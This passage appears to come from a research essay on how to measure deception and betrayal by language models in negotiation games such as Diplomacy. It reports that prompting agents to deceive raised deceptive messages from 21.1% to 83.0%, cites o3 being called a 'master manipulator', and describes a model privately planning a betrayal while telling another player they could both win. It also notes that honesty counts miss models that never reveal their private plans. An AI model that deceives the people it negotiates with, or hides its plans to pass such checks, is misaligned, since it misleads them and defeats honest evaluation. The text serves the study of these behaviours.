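| Negotiate with one partner | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| Ask for more favorable deals | 30.9% | 0.024 |
| Seek more support | 30.9% | 0.041 |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 |

The instruction to deceive raised the share of negotiations containing a deceptive message from 21.1% to 83.0%. The agents also kept fewer of their agreements, 62.2% compared with 70.6% before. The payoff had not changed, so the difference in behavior came from the prompt.

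The changes in win rate were much less clear than the changes in deception and in how readily agents accepted deals. No change in win rate had a p-value below 0.01, the threshold that a common correction for five comparisons requires. The agents in these tests also played only against other language models. The human players in a separate part of the study made more counteroffers, so they might have been harder to exploit.

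Researchers could run a similar test in Diplomacy by giving the same models a different scoring rule in each group of games, but they would need many games to show that the rule changed the ranking. Suppose they wanted to detect a change of 10.7 percentage points in the gap between two models' win rates, which is the difference between 25% and 14.3%. With similar win rates, this would take about 420 games in each of four groups (two models under two rules), or about 1,700 in total. O'Neill and colleagues ran more than 1,100 games, so an experiment of this size is feasible, though a full game of Diplomacy would probably cost more than one of theirs.

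### Reading betrayal rates

People often describe models by how they treat their allies. On Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page, the developers called o3 a "master manipulator" that won by lying and backstabbing. They wrote that Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* also reported that the most successful models learned to lie and betray.

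These descriptions may be accurate for the games the developers watched, but they don't show how a model would behave under another rule. Suppose model P betrays an ally whenever it gains at least five points out of 100, and model Q does so only for at least ten. In the invented position, B can safely take three centers from C on the last turn. If both models know the rule and calculate correctly, they make these choices:

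| Scoring rule | B's gain | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw-size | 0 | Stays loyal | Stays loyal |
| Center count | 8.8 | Attacks | Stays loyal |
| Sum of squares | 15.1 | Attacks | Attacks |

Both models would appear loyal under draw-size scoring and treacherous under sum-of-squares scoring. The difference between them would appear only under center-count scoring. To compare how strongly models resist betrayal, researchers need to vary the gain from betraying and see at what point each model changes its choice.

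The prompt matters for the same reason. If a model is told that only a win with 18 centers counts, as in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, its refusal to betray anyone while losing may mean that it prioritizes loyalty over winning, or that it failed to find a profitable attack. Under draw-size scoring, the same loyalty could be the best way to protect its share of the draw.

The evidence about o3 is also inconsistent. Its good relationships in the *Democratizing Diplomacy* benchmark, which some of the same developers ran, suggested that it was reluctant to attack allies. It may have needed to lie less against the weak opponents there, or it may have hidden its lies well.

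The length of the game can change a model's reputation too. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* covered Payne and Alloui-Cros's prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Gemini almost stopped cooperating when the game was likely to be short, but cooperated nearly as often as OpenAI's model when the game was likely to be long. The headline therefore describes the short games much better than the long ones.

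Researchers also use different definitions of dishonesty. O'Neill and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro sent deceptive messages in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the mixed group of models. Yet it kept 77.7% of its agreements, compared with the group's 70.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less honest than the group by the first measure but more reliable by the second. The two measures can give different results because a player can keep every promise while hiding its objective, or break a promise it meant to keep.

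The same measure of reliability can cover different kinds of promises. Humans kept 65.4% of their agreements in that study, but they rarely promised to send troops to an opponent, averaging 0.063 such promises per deal compared with 0.382 for the mixed group. A player who sends troops gives something up, while a promise not to attack may require no sacrifice if the player had no plans to attack. A model that makes only easy promises can therefore look more reliable than one that makes harder ones.

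Detecting a lie usually requires some evidence of what the player believed. *So Long Sucker*, a forum post about language models playing a bargaining game of that name, reports 107 cases in which a model's private thoughts contradicted its public statements. In one case, a model planned to betray Blue after using it to eliminate Yellow, while telling Yellow that they could both win by working together. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, never used the private channel in 146 games. A count of such contradictions would make it look honest even if its promises were misleading, because the test had no record of its private plans.

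Some games require only certain players to lie. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which a good team tries to identify and execute a secret enemy called the Demon. The evil team has to bluff to protect the Demon, while good players benefit from sharing information with those they trust. A model that plays for the evil team more often will probably tell more lies, so a fair comparison would separate the results by team.

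Diplomacy doesn't assign anyone the role of liar, but a strong position can create more opportunities for betrayal. A power with 14 centers may have several neighbors it could attack, while a power with one center may have none. If a better model reaches strong positions more often, it could betray allies more often per game even if it takes a smaller share of its opportunities. Researchers can check this by comparing models in the same position, with the same promise to an ally and the same gain from breaking it.
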